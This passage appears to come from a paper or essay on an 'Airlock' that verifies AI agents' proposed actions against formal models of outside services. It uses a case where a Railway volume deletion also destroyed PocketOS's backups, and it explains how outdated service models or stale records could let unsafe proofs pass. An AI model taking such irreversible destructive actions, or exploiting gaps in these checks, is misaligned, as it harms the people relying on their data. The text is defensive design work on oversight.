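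The Airlock can account for an outside service if the service's behaviour is in the model. If the model for `volumeDelete` had included the loss of backups that Railway documented, and the contract had required a backup to exist, no agent could have proved that the deletion was acceptable. But this protection would have depended on the model's author noticing a sentence in the documentation. When Railway introduced its 48-hour delay, a model that allowed for immediate deletion would have become stricter than necessary, which is safe. If Railway had instead switched from delayed to immediate deletion, a model that assumed the delay would have become false, and the Airlock would have kept accepting proofs based on it.

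The recorded state can also go out of date without any call. Ciliberto and colleagues distinguish a record that a service reported a booking as confirmed at a certain time from a record that the booking is confirmed now. If the booking is later cancelled, only the first record remains true. A contract that relies only on records of the first kind is easier to keep accurate, but it doesn't guarantee that the family has a room.

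To confine a call beyond this boundary, the service has to take part. Adam and colleagues suggest that web services could publish contracts similar to their synopses, or enforce the customer's policy themselves. The customer would still have to trust a published contract. A service could enforce the policy by issuing a credential that lets its holder delete volumes but not backups. With such a credential, Railway's servers would have had to refuse either the cascade to the backups or the whole deletion, and PocketOS would have kept a backup it could restore.
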